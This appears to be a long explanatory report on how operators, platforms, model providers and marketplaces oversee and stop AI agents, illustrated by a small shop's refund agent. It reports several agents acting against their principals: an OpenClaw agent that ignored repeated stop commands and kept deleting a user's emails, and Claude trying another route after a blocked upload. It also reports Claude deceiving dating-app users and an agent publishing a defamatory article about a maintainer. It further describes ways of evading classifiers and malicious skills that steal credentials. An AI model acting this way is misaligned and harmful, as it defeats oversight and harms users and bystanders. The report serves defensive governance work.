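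Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, and no participant risked real money. Participants felt equally in control under all three methods, so an operator's sense of control is a poor guide to how well a method protects them.

Grouping helps most when the rules settle routine cases in advance. If the shop's agent handles 200 refunds a month and asks the owner about each one, the owner will probably just click through them quickly. The shop could instead allow refunds up to €50, ask the owner about those between €50 and €100, and forbid anything larger. If one refund in ten falls in the middle group, the owner gets 20 prompts a month.

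Each prompt should give the order, the amount and the customer's complaint. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether an action is recoverable, so the prompt should warn that the shop can't easily get the money back.

When an agent is refused one action, it often looks for another way to reach the same goal. Anthropic reports that in its own offices, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed, and the automatic check blocked the attempt. If the owner objects to the goal itself, the owner has to say so or stop the agent.

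### An agent that would not stop

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails from the inbox of its user, Meta researcher Summer Yue. Yue had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. This had worked well on a small test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was much larger, and the conversation became too long for the model to process at once.

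OpenClaw then carried out *compaction*. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that this compresses earlier material so that a long session can continue. The compressed version left out the instruction to wait.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes the screenshots. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes Yue told it not to do that, then to stop, and finally wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands to clear out old messages. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the Mac mini hosting it. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the deletions ended only when Yue shut down all the processes on that machine. The OECD's AI incident monitor records the case as *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue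 OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

The instruction to wait was part of the conversation, so compaction could remove it. A mail credential that allowed reading but not deleting, or a check in the harness that required approval for every deletion, would have stayed in force however long the conversation became.

The stop messages had a similar weakness. A chat message is only more text for the model unless the harness treats it as a command and ends the run. Operators therefore need a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the model, and they should test it from the device they usually carry. One option, which can work from a phone, is to withdraw the agent's access in the mail provider's settings.

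Afterwards the agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. That promise gives no protection, because the same model would behave the same way after another compaction unless someone changed its permissions or harness.

A good stop control may matter more as operators gain experience. Anthropic's measurements, cited in the Singapore Consensus, suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

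### Four steps to a full stop

If the shop's agent starts refunding every order, the owner should first stop it. Closing the chat window doesn't do this, and even closing the main program may leave a script running that the agent started earlier. If the agent uses OpenClaw's sandbox, the owner should also check for leftover containers. OpenClaw has commands to list and remove them. Otherwise, it removes them only after they have gone unused for 24 hours or are seven days old.

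The next step is to revoke the agent's credentials. If a thief has copied the Stripe key, switching off the shop's computer won't stop the thief from using it, so the owner has to cancel the key at Stripe. An owner who is away from the computer should cancel the key first, since that stops the refunds even while the agent is still running. NVIDIA notes that operators can replace or revoke credentials in OpenShell without restarting the sandbox. Revoking access there stops the agent from using the key, but not a thief who has a copy.

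The owner then has to look for scheduled work. An agent may have created a task for nine o'clock the next morning, and the task can start when someone switches the program back on. OpenClaw's sandbox denies the agent its scheduling tool by default, but this doesn't help the many operators who leave the sandbox off. TechSpot reports that in version 2.0, one-time approvals expire if an automation's behaviour changes. The owner also has to cancel any emails or payments already queued at another company through that company.

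Undoing the effects is the hardest step, and success depends on what the agent did. The owner can restore deleted files from a backup. A policy engine such as Tether can discard changes to files before they take effect, but not after it has accepted them. Nobody can recall an email that a customer has read, and the shop would have to ask the customer to pay again to recover a mistaken refund.

For such actions, a delay can replace an undo button. The shop could hold all refunds until 6 p.m. in a queue run by a program that the agent can't change. If the agent went wrong at 10 a.m. and the owner noticed at 4 p.m., every refund would still be in the queue. Honest customers would wait a few hours longer, but few would notice because card refunds commonly take several days to arrive.

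## What can a low-code platform control on its customers' behalf?

The company behind a hosted low-code platform can record or block an agent's actions whether or not the builder cooperates, because it runs the harness, supplies the connectors and holds the customer's account. Many of the agent's logs, limits and stop controls exist before the customer builds anything, whereas someone who runs an agent on their own computer has to set them up.

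Microsoft's Copilot Studio is a well-documented example. Microsoft points out that the platform controls an agent's code and arranges its credentials, which developers do themselves when they write an agent from scratch. Each new agent gets its own identity for logging in to other services. According to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*, nobody at the customer's company, not even an administrator, can log in with that identity. Calls to connectors go through Microsoft's platform, which checks them against the company's rules, so an attacker who obtained the identity couldn't use it to open a mailbox directly.

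### The first draft

Suppose the shop has grown to 50 employees, and someone in customer service builds the refund agent in Copilot Studio. The agent starts automatically whenever a customer's email arrives.

The employee works in an *environment*, a separate workspace with its own agents and settings. A company can keep one environment for experiments and another for agents in real use, and give each its own rules. Microsoft's *Building trustworthy AI* recommends sorting agents by risk. Employees can build low-risk agents without asking anyone, but with limits on data and sharing. Agents with more sensitive data or a wider audience need a review, and those tied to core systems need deliberate control from the first day. An agent that pays out money belongs in this last group.

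As soon as someone drafts an agent in Copilot Studio, the platform creates an identity for it in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing logins, and records the owner as the agent's *sponsor*, the person accountable for it. Collab365's *Copilot Studio agents now receive Entra identities* reports that this was automatic by July 2026. Companies could opt out at first, but the software company Simform reports that this option ended the same month.

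The draft also appears in an inventory, usually within 20 minutes. According to Microsoft, the inventory shows details including who created the agent, which connectors it uses, how users log in and where people can reach it. Once an agent is live, the inventory describes only the published version. If the employee adds a connector to a new draft, the administrator won't see it there until the employee publishes the change.

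Entra has a more serious gap for the refund agent. It lists the connectors an agent can use so that security staff can review them, but the list includes only Microsoft's own connectors and certified ones, not tool servers. If the employee connects the agent to Stripe's tool server, an administrator who checks the list won't see that the agent can issue refunds.

The sponsor can also leave the company. Simform found that sponsorship then passes to the sponsor's manager only if an administrator has set up a procedure for it and the company's records name the manager. Otherwise the agent keeps running under the former employee's name. Microsoft's admin center lists agents without owners, and an administrator can assign them new owners.

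### Which connectors it can combine

Next, the employee connects the mailbox, the order records and the payment service. By default, Microsoft makes every connector available to every builder. An administrator can restrict connectors with a *data policy*, which sorts them into Business, Non-business and Blocked groups. Microsoft explains that an agent can't combine Business and Non-business connectors, because data can't pass between the two groups.

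The company could put mail, orders and payments in the Business group and a social network in the Non-business group. The employee could then build an agent that handles refunds or one that posts to the social network, but not one that does both, because it might publish a customer's order. A data policy can also stop builders from adding skills, and it can limit an agent's web requests to approved addresses. If a draft breaks the policy, the builder sees an error message and can't publish the agent. Microsoft has enforced these policies for all customers since early 2025 and no longer allows exemptions for individual agents.

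The grouping controls which services an agent can combine, but not what it does with them. Mail and order records are both in Business, so the refund agent could still email one customer's order history to another. The policy also can't enforce the €100 limit, so the company still needs a check that runs before the refund tool.

Guidance for staff of Britain's National Health Service shows the same division. *Copilot Extensibility FAQ's* describes how to request connectors that aren't enabled, and forbids staff to use agents for any clinical activity. Software can enforce the restriction on connectors, but the clinical ban depends mostly on staff obeying it, because a document connector works equally well for a rota and a patient's treatment plan.

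### Whose permissions it uses

When the employee connects the order system, the agent needs a login for it. With *end-user credentials*, each person who uses the agent signs in, and the agent can do only what that person could do. Alternatively, the agent can use the builder's login for everyone. Microsoft allows both by default and warns that an agent with its builder's login can give users data, or perform actions, that their own accounts don't permit.

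This default weakens an assurance in *Building trustworthy AI*, which tells companies that agents "generally operate as the calling user" and gain no new permissions. If a finance manager builds an agent with their own login and shares it with 30 colleagues, all 30 get some of the manager's access.

An administrator can forbid agents throughout an environment from using their builders' logins. Microsoft planned to make this option generally available on 25 August 2026, off by default, according to a notice that the IT company itelio republished. Turning it on immediately affects all existing agents in that environment. It would disable the refund agent, because a customer's email starts that agent and no employee is present to sign in. Microsoft warns that agents started by events or schedules will fail.

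The company therefore has to allow a stored login for the agent that handles money without supervision. It can limit the risk by giving the agent its own environment and a separate account that can only look up orders and issue refunds. The inventory can help an administrator find other agents with stored logins, since it records whether the builder or the user supplies the login for each connector action.

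### Release

People normally need a company login to chat with a new Copilot Studio agent. Unless a data policy forbids it, the builder can remove this requirement and let anyone with the link use the agent. Administrators can also set *sharing limits*, which restrict how widely a builder can share an agent. Microsoft presents these limits as a way to keep an agent from spreading before the IT department has certified it.

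A builder submits an agent meant for colleagues in Teams or Copilot to the IT department. *Publish your Microsoft Copilot Studio agents to Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Riley) describes how an administrator approves the agent and employees then find it in the company's Agent Store. But customers reach the refund agent by email, so it doesn't need to be in the store, and the company shouldn't count on this approval step to catch it.

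A more dependable method is to keep employees from releasing agents from the environment where they experiment. The administrator can block every publishing channel there, and *event triggers*, the settings that let an incoming email start a run. The employee can still build and test the refund agent. After a review, an administrator sets it up in the environment for live agents, where triggers work.

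### Checks at run time and remote shutdown

Microsoft's platform checks connector calls against the customer's policies again when the agent runs. If an administrator blocks a payment connector on Tuesday, an agent published on Monday can no longer use it.

Companies can also write *Conditional Access* rules, which can, for example, refuse a login from an unfamiliar network. For agent identities, Microsoft currently enforces these rules only when the agent runs in Teams. An administrator can write a rule for the refund agent and see the agent listed in Entra, but the rule will have no effect if the agent answers email. According to Simform, the company would also need an Agent 365 licence for every user. Agent 365 is Microsoft's service for managing agents from many sources, and it costs $15 per user per month when bought separately (Microsoft, 2026).

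If the refund agent goes wrong, an administrator can *quarantine* it. Employees can still see a quarantined agent, but nobody can use it. According to Microsoft, the administrator does this by sending a command to a programming interface with the ID numbers of the agent and its environment. The company should write down these details and rehearse the command in advance. With chatbots from an older version of the product, the interface reports success but the chatbot keeps running.

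The admin center also has a Block button, which needs no programming. It blocks Copilot Studio agents across Copilot, Teams, Outlook and other Microsoft 365 programs. For agents that employees built in SharePoint or Foundry, two other Microsoft products, Microsoft says the button works only in Copilot Chat. Microsoft doesn't specify whether quarantine interrupts a run that has already started, so the company should also cancel the agent's Stripe key.

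The table shows what a company gets if its administrator does nothing, and what the administrator can change.

| Control | Starting position | What an administrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Inventory** | Includes Copilot Studio agents and their drafts | Use Agent 365 to add agents from other companies' platforms |
| **Agent identity** | Automatic for new agents | Add Conditional Access rules, with paid licences |
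| **Connectors** | Every builder can use all of them | Sort them into groups or block them |
| **Event triggers** | Allowed | Block them |
| **Builder's login** | Allowed | Forbid it, which disables unattended agents |
| **User login** | Required, but the builder can remove it | Prevent builders from removing it |
| **Sharing limits** | None until an administrator sets them | Restrict how widely builders can share |
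| **Quarantine** | Available to certain administrators | Send the command |

### What other platforms disclose

Copilot Studio is unusually well documented. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) records what companies across the industry had disclosed about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. Thirteen of the 30 are enterprise platforms, which businesses use to build agents for their own work. They include products from Microsoft, Salesforce, ServiceNow, HubSpot and n8n.

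The researchers started with 95 candidate products. They kept those that could perform general tasks with little setup, make at least three tool calls without help and change things outside the conversation. Each product also had to attract wide public interest or come from a large or important developer. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, such as its stop controls and safety tests, and a second person reviewed every entry. The researchers used only public material and ran no tests of their own. All the companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of them sent substantive comments.

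The Index rates autonomy from level 1, where a person directs the work, to level 5, where a person only observes. On enterprise platforms, people usually configure an agent at level 1 or 2, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5. On six of the 13 platforms, including Copilot Studio and n8n, an event such as a new email can start a run that involves no person. The employee can see and correct each step while building the refund agent, but after release it handles hundreds of emails that the employee never reads.

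Public information about safeguards for that later stage is thin:

- **Monitoring:** for many of the enterprise platforms, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell whether a customer can monitor individual runs.
- **Stopping:** HubSpot, IBM and n8n documented no way to stop an agent. Some other platforms let a customer stop only all agents at once or withdraw the agent from use.
- **Guardrails:** seven of the 13 platforms described guardrails that customers could set up, but no sandbox or other containment.
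- **Safety testing:** outside testers had examined three of the 30 products, and four products or models came with safety evaluations specific to agents. None of these was an enterprise platform.

The Index has eight fields on safety and evaluation, or 104 entries across the 13 platforms. The researchers found no information for 69 of those entries (66%), compared with 44% for chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

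An empty field doesn't prove that a control is missing, since a company may describe its controls only to paying customers. Some of the Index is also out of date. In March 2026, for example, a company still had to switch on agent identities in Copilot Studio. These problems are less likely to explain the findings on testing, because a company with good results has a strong reason to publish them.

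Enterprise platforms tend to offer data security certificates instead, such as SOC 2, an audit standard for how a company protects its customers' data. A SOC 2 report can reassure the shop that the platform stores its order records carefully, but it doesn't measure how often a hidden instruction in an email would cause the refund agent to pay. Platforms have a reasonable excuse for not testing every agent, since they don't know which tools and instructions a customer will choose. But they could build a few typical agents, including one that reads email and issues refunds, and publish how those agents respond to attacks.

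HubSpot, which sells software for managing customer relations, limits its Breeze agents mainly through the tools and user roles it permits. Builders fill in templates, and the platform chooses one of OpenAI's models for them. Most of the tools work on a company's internal records, so a faulty agent has fewer ways to affect outsiders. By default, a person must approve an agent's actions, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. Approval, like Microsoft's rule that users must sign in themselves, requires someone to be present, so neither safeguard works for an agent like the shop's, which has to answer email at night.

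### Agents outside the inventory

A platform's controls apply only to agents that the platform can find. Microsoft's Cyber Pulse report states that 29% of employees use unapproved agents for work and that 47% of organisations have security controls specifically for generative AI. Microsoft sells such controls. Still, anyone who can install OpenClaw at home can also install it on a work laptop.

Microsoft has responded by searching for these agents. Agent 365 can import lists of agents from Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. When the service launched in May 2026, customers in an early-access program could also see which of their Windows computers were running OpenClaw and block the common ways of starting it. Microsoft said it would add similar detection for other agents, including Claude Code. Microsoft's network controls can also restrict which websites a local agent reaches from a work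 device.

These searches work only if the company manages the device or the cloud account. If the employee runs OpenClaw on a Mac at home and gives it the password to the shop's customer mailbox, Agent 365 cannot search that Mac. The company can still protect the mailbox by requiring a second proof of identity at login or by requiring its approval before a program can connect.

Makers of low-code products also have less control when customers host the software themselves. A company can run n8n, or a similar product called Dify, on its own server. The product looks much like Copilot Studio to its users, but the maker doesn't hold the account, the logs or the credentials. The maker can build access rules and a stop button into the software, but the customer decides whether to use them. The maker also can't install security updates for the customer, which helps explain why so many exposed n8n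 servers run old versions.

Microsoft lists n8n among the companies whose agents work with Agent 365, so a customer can bring n8n agents back under central management if whoever runs the n8n server cooperates. On Copilot Studio, an administrator can quarantine an agent even if the builder objects. But if the customer service team runs n8n on a rented server that the IT department doesn't know about, the administrator has no way to quarantine its agents.

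### The platform's interest in easy adoption

Platform companies earn more when customers build more agents. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May. When the figure was 40 million, Office 365 for IT Pros asked in *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026) how many of those agents did useful work. Customers may not have built many of the agents themselves, because each company's registry also includes agents from Microsoft and its partners.

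This interest may explain which controls Microsoft switches on. An automatic identity and a place in the inventory require no effort from the builder. Restrictions on connectors, triggers and borrowed logins would make some agents fail on the first day, and Microsoft leaves these to the administrator. The required user login is an exception because it limits who can use a new agent, although the builder can remove it.

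Microsoft defends a permissive approach in *Building trustworthy AI*, arguing that if a company only forbids things, employees will build agents where nobody can see them. The argument has some force, because an agent in Copilot Studio with loose rules leaves a record and has an off switch, while the same agent on an employee's home computer may have neither. But the survey figure of 29% doesn't show that strict rules drove employees to unapproved agents. Some may have preferred another product or not known that the company had an approved one.

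The argument also doesn't justify every default. Microsoft could require an administrator to approve each unattended agent before it uses its builder's login, and employees could still build freely. It could also include the search for unapproved agents in its ordinary business subscriptions. Agent 365 will cost the shop $9,000 a year at the standalone price if all 50 employees use agents.

An administrator can correct most of the defaults without buying anything more. One data policy can cover all of the company's current and future environments, with an exception for the one that holds reviewed agents. Microsoft rates classifying connectors as medium effort, because security staff, platform engineers and builders have to agree on it. A company with 50 employees may have one person doing all the IT work, and its refund agent will probably run on Microsoft's default settings.

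## What can model providers, extension marketplaces and hosts do?

If the customer service employee builds the refund agent with OpenClaw on a rented server, there is no platform that could quarantine it. The agent still depends on other companies, which might include Anthropic for the model, ClawHub for the skills and a hosting company for the server. Each can withdraw what it supplies, but none runs the agent, and each sees only part of what the agent does.

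### How a model provider polices its customers

A provider that rents out a model receives the prompts and produces the tool calls, so it can check both for misuse. Anthropic's usage policy sets out what customers may not do with Claude. *Classifiers*, programs that sort text into categories, screen requests automatically and can block them before the model answers. Rate limits cap how much an account can use in a given period, which slows down a runaway agent whatever its purpose. If an account seems to be reselling access or operating from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, the company can demand proof of identity, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

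A ban works no matter where the harness is running. The refund agent would stop at its next request to Claude, though any script it had already started could keep running.

Anthropic (2026) studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026), these were only the cases with enough detail to analyse, so the number doesn't show how many accounts the company bans or how much misuse it misses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also covers only a selection of the most notable cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases are still useful because they include several in which Anthropic says its safeguards worked poorly.

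### The dating apps

One of those cases involved a studio in China that built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Its software passed users' messages to Claude with instructions to play a character and never admit to being automated. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these characters talking to at least 25,000 people, who paid for extra messages. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, hired to reassure suspicious users on video calls.

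Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed the deception or the charges. In a few cases, including when users disclosed a serious illness, the model's reasoning mentioned the harm, but Claude still answered in character.

Most of the studio's accounts came through *proxy networks*, which relay requests to disguise their origin. Anthropic says it often catches such accounts through general checks for account abuse, which don't depend on what a conversation is about. It banned the studio's accounts, alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio used, and gave Apple and Google details of the apps.

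### What providers miss

A model provider can't observe what happens outside the conversation. If a dishonest shop used an agent to sell lamps that didn't exist, Anthropic would see polite answers about delivery times but couldn't tell that no lamps had been shipped. The company acknowledges a similar limit with propaganda campaigns: "Our visibility into these operations ends once it's live." But it can see a campaign being planned, which a social network usually can't.

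Operators can also divide a job among several models. The dating studio used Claude for the conversations, a smaller model to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third to make profile pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work.

A user whose request is blocked may take it to a competitor. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The request came through a service that gave dozens of researchers covert access to Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator was back within days. The service's developer then set it up to send biology questions to more permissive models,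 and added a test to check that prompts Claude would normally reject didn't reach it.

Some of the service's users reached Claude through partners with *zero data retention*, meaning the provider doesn't store prompts. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't review earlier conversations.

Limits on each account do little against a customer with thousands of accounts. Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, sending nearly three million exchanges a day at the peak. After Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic moved to another. These are Anthropic's own claims about a competitor, but the same method would work for anyone who wanted to run many agents unnoticed.

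Resold access hides who the customer is. One account in Anthropic's report served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Stolen keys are worse, because the activity appears under the victim's name. A political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. If thieves used the shop's key this way, Anthropic could detect the attack and close the shop's account.

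None of these checks applies to an open-weight model on the operator's own machine.

### Why Google and Anthropic restricted OpenClaw

In early 2026, many people ran OpenClaw through consumer subscriptions meant for the AI companies' apps. VentureBeat (2026) reported that some Claude subscribers paid $20 to $200 a month, but their use of the model through OpenClaw and similar agents was worth hundreds or even thousands of dollars more. Anthropic's own tools keep costs down by reusing text the model has already processed, which outside agents often failed to do.

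Google acted first. OpenClaw users had been signing in through Antigravity, Google's coding product, to get Gemini models at a subsidised price, according to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* (2026). Google cut off many of them shortly before 23 February, and some said they had lost their entire Google accounts, VentureBeat reported.

Business Today (2026) quotes Google DeepMind engineer Varun Mohan, who complained of "malicious usage", but the problems he described were overloaded servers, limited capacity and a breach of the terms of service. A user's post on Google's forum, *Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity for Open Source CLI Users*, quotes a clause that forbids using Antigravity "in connection with products not provided by us." On 27 February, Google announced that it was restoring the restricted accounts. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported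 that Google kept the ban on outside tools but advised people who wanted to use one to get an API key. Google probably did not consider OpenClaw too dangerous, since it told people how to keep running such agents on Gemini.

Anthropic's restriction took effect on 4 April, and the stated reasons were again cost and capacity. It also left the API open to users who paid for it, though The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reported that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, who had by then joined Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

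In May, Anthropic announced that subscribers could use outside agents again from 15 June, with a separate monthly credit. It paused that plan on the day it was due to start. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), third-party app use still counts towards ordinary subscription limits. But Anthropic's terms forbid developers from routing requests through their users' subscriptions, and the company reserves the right to enforce this without notice. A builder who sells refund agents to other shops therefore needs API keys. A shop owner who runs OpenClaw on a personal subscription relies on a policy that changed repeatedly within three months.

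Neither restriction made any agent safer, since the same agent could do the same things with an API key. But they showed that a provider can single out customers who use a particular kind of harness. One way is to look for text typical of that harness in the requests. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company DeepSeek identified users of certain coding agents this way. An operator who can edit the harness could probably remove that text.

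### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub decides which skills it offers to OpenClaw users, but at first it checked very little. The Hacker News (2026) reported that anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill.

The security company Koi (2026) then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with help from an OpenClaw agent, and a researcher confirmed the agent's findings. Koi found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to come from a single campaign that it named ClawHavoc.

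Most of these skills contained no malware themselves. Suppose the employee wants to connect the refund agent to the shop's mailbox and finds a professional-looking skill called "google-workspace". Its instructions require installing another program first. On Windows, this program comes in a password-protected file, which antivirus scanners can't look inside. On a Mac, the employee pastes in a command that downloads Atomic Stealer, which copies saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

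Of the other six, two had otherwise working code with a hidden line that gave the attacker control of the machine when someone used the skill normally. Three came with a fake login tool. The last was disguised as a weather tool and sent the agent's settings file, where operators keep their keys, to an outside address.

Other researchers published different numbers. Paul McCarty found 386 malicious skills, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* (2026). Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's estimate of 17%. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) also reports Snyk's count of skills that expose passwords or keys.

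| Who counted | When, in 2026 | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Early February | Malicious skills in the whole registry | 341 of 2,857 (12%) |
| McCarty | 1–3 February | Malicious skills that used one attack server | 386 |
| Bitdefender | Reported in early February | Malicious skills among those it analysed | About 17% |
| Snyk | Reported in early February | Skills that expose credentials | 283 of 3,984 (7%) |
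| Koi | By 16 February | Malicious skills found since the audit began | 824, with more than 10,700 skills listed (under 8%) |

The first two counts shouldn't be added together. The ClawHavoc skills and McCarty's 386 used the same attack server, so they are largely the same skills, counted at slightly different times. Koi's total more than doubled in about two weeks, but the registry nearly quadrupled, so the malicious share fell. Bitdefender's percentage applies only to the skills it analysed. Snyk counted carelessly written skills, most of which may have had honest authors.

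None of these figures measures how many people lost data. Skills from one publisher, hightower6eu, had almost 7,000 downloads, but a download does no harm if the user ignores the instruction to install something else. Download counts are also easy to fake. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly inflated the count for a backdoored test skill, and many users then installed it.

### What ClawHub changed

The OpenClaw team was slow at first to remove malicious skills. McCarty contacted the team several times, and Steinberger replied that he had too much to do. In early February, most of the malicious skills McCarty had found were still available.

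ClawHub then let users report skills and began scanning every new one with VirusTotal, Google's malware-checking service. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* explains that part of the scan uses a language model to work out what a skill does, including whether it downloads outside files. ClawHub approves skills that appear harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It rescans skills daily, which helps if a previously harmless skill starts pointing to malware. The scan can't reliably catch instructions written to manipulate an agent, and Steinberger called it only one layer of defence.

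VirusTotal scanned the skill packages but not the comments beneath them, and attackers soon exploited this. Help Net Security's *Fake troubleshooting tip on ClawHub leads to infostealer infection* (2026) reports that by 23 February, they were posting fake troubleshooting tips as comments under popular, legitimate skills. The tips contained a disguised command that installed Atomic Stealer.

ClawHub responded faster in June to a problem with misleading skill names. The security company Manifold had found 23 skills that outsiders had published under names beginning with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/", as if they were official (Underhill, 2026, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*). DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能* reported that ClawHub tightened its naming rules on the day Manifold disclosed the problem and removed all 23 skills within two days. Nobody had found malicious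 code in them.

Digital signatures could also help against impersonation, because they let a user's software check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it. But a valid signature on one file doesn't make the whole package safe. In November, the security company AIR described fake "improved" versions of popular skills for coding agents. Each contained a genuine, correctly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, and the updater loaded the attacker's file from the same folder. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), another marketplace, skills.sh, still listed one of these skills with passing marks from three security audits.

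Taking a skill off ClawHub doesn't remove it from computers that already have it. ClawHub could use its installation records to directly warn many of the people who installed it.

### Hosts and code repositories

A hosting company can shut down a server, but it has little reason to suspect a small agent. If the refund agent runs on a rented server, the host sees encrypted connections to Anthropic, the mail service and Stripe, and these look much the same whether the refunds are honest or fraudulent. Hosts therefore depend largely on complaints, and victims may not know which host to contact. A customer who receives someone else's order history can identify the shop and its mail service, but usually not the server where the agent runs.

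Attackers can keep using a server even after its address has been well publicised. McCarty had identified the main attack server behind the malicious skills by 3 February, but nearly three weeks later the fake tips on ClawHub were directing people to the same address. Either nobody had persuaded the host to shut it down, or the attackers had restored it. The program in AIR's report had 64 fallback addresses, so closing one server would not have been enough to stop it.

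Code repositories have a similar problem with copies. The account that first published the fake skills in AIR's report no longer exists, but on 26 November AIR still found the malicious files in 487 public projects. Of these, 413 were *forks*, copies that any user can make of someone else's project. Another 20 belonged to a legitimate developer whose stolen login the attacker had used to add the files. Those projects needed the malicious files removed, since deleting the projects would have punished the developer.

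### An early argument about decentralised agents

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) foresaw several of these difficulties almost two years before OpenClaw appeared. They define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. For most of their proposals, they assume that a company runs the agent, or at least its model, for its users. That company receives the inputs and outputs, so it can check them as they arrive, keep logs, or attach an identifier to the agent's actions. They expected a large share of agents to depend on such companies, because the most capable models were available only through them.

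They also recognised that people could avoid this oversight by running downloadable agents on their own or rented machines, or by combining systems from several companies so that no single company would see enough to be concerned. The dating studio worked much like this, as did the service that sent sensitive biology questions to whichever model would answer them.

For decentralised agents, Chan and colleagues proposed two other points of control. One was the companies that supply computing power, which could notice a large deployment by its heavy use and ask the customer for proof of monitoring. This proposal is less useful now, because an operator who rents a model needs only a small server for the harness, while the heavy computing happens at the model provider. The hacker with the stolen keys targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14 while working alone. The idea still makes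 sense for someone running thousands of agents on open-weight models in a data centre.

The other was the services that agents use. A bank, for example, could refuse agents that lacked an identifier from a trusted company. Stripe's approval rules for agent-tagged keys are a step in this direction. Chan and colleagues warned that agents could get around such conditions by using a service the way a person does. Stripe's rules have a related gap, since a harness can still connect with an ordinary key.

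ClawHub fits neither proposal well. A bank can refuse an agent's next request, but ClawHub supplies a copy of a skill and has no role in how the agent then uses it. Marketplace controls therefore have to apply mostly before installation, when a malicious skill is most likely to look harmless.

A case reported by Anthropic supports the paper's warning about privacy. Anthropic says that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude. In one, a user whom Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese military asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a particular person. Other requests contained working passwords for several large companies. These customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model and did not know that Anthropic could examine their data. Better monitoring of agents would give model providers more reason to look at such material,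 including the emails of customers who never chose to deal with an AI company.

Chan and colleagues also worried that relying on a few companies would leave users exposed to those companies' interests. The restrictions on OpenClaw were a fairly mild example, because people could keep using the same models if they paid more. If a provider closed the shop's API account by mistake, the owner would have to find another provider or switch to an open-weight model. If the owner chose an open-weight model, no model provider could notice if someone hijacked the agent.

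## How can outsiders tell whose agent they are dealing with?

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun used the GitHub account "crabby-rathbun" to offer a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a free charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down. Matplotlib requires a person to take part in new contributions, and the maintainers had reserved this task for beginners. The agent then published a 1,100-word article accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, ego and fear of competition. It had searched the web for personal information about him, and it presented invented details as fact. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent.

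### What Shambaugh could find out

Shambaugh knew before the article appeared that he was dealing with an agent. It identified itself as one, and Willison (2026) noticed that its profile contained the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji typical of OpenClaw.

Finding the operator was much harder. Shambaugh's series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reported that nobody claimed the agent in the first few days, although it was still active on GitHub. An early post in the series, quoted in Slashdot's *Autonomous AI Agent Apparently Tries to Blackmail Maintainer Who Rejected Its Code*, points out that people can run OpenClaw without identifying themselves to anyone. GitHub presumably held an email address and connection records for the account, but Shambaugh could not see them.

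Shambaugh asked for help analysing the agent's behaviour, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract its activity from GitHub's public data. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the article eight hours into that stretch. He considered this good evidence that it was running by itself. The data didn't help locate the operator, because the agent mostly responded to other people and its busiest hours reflected when American users were online.

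Shambaugh also invited the owner to come forward, anonymously if they wished. To prove ownership, they would send him a unique code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts, which only someone who controlled the account could do.

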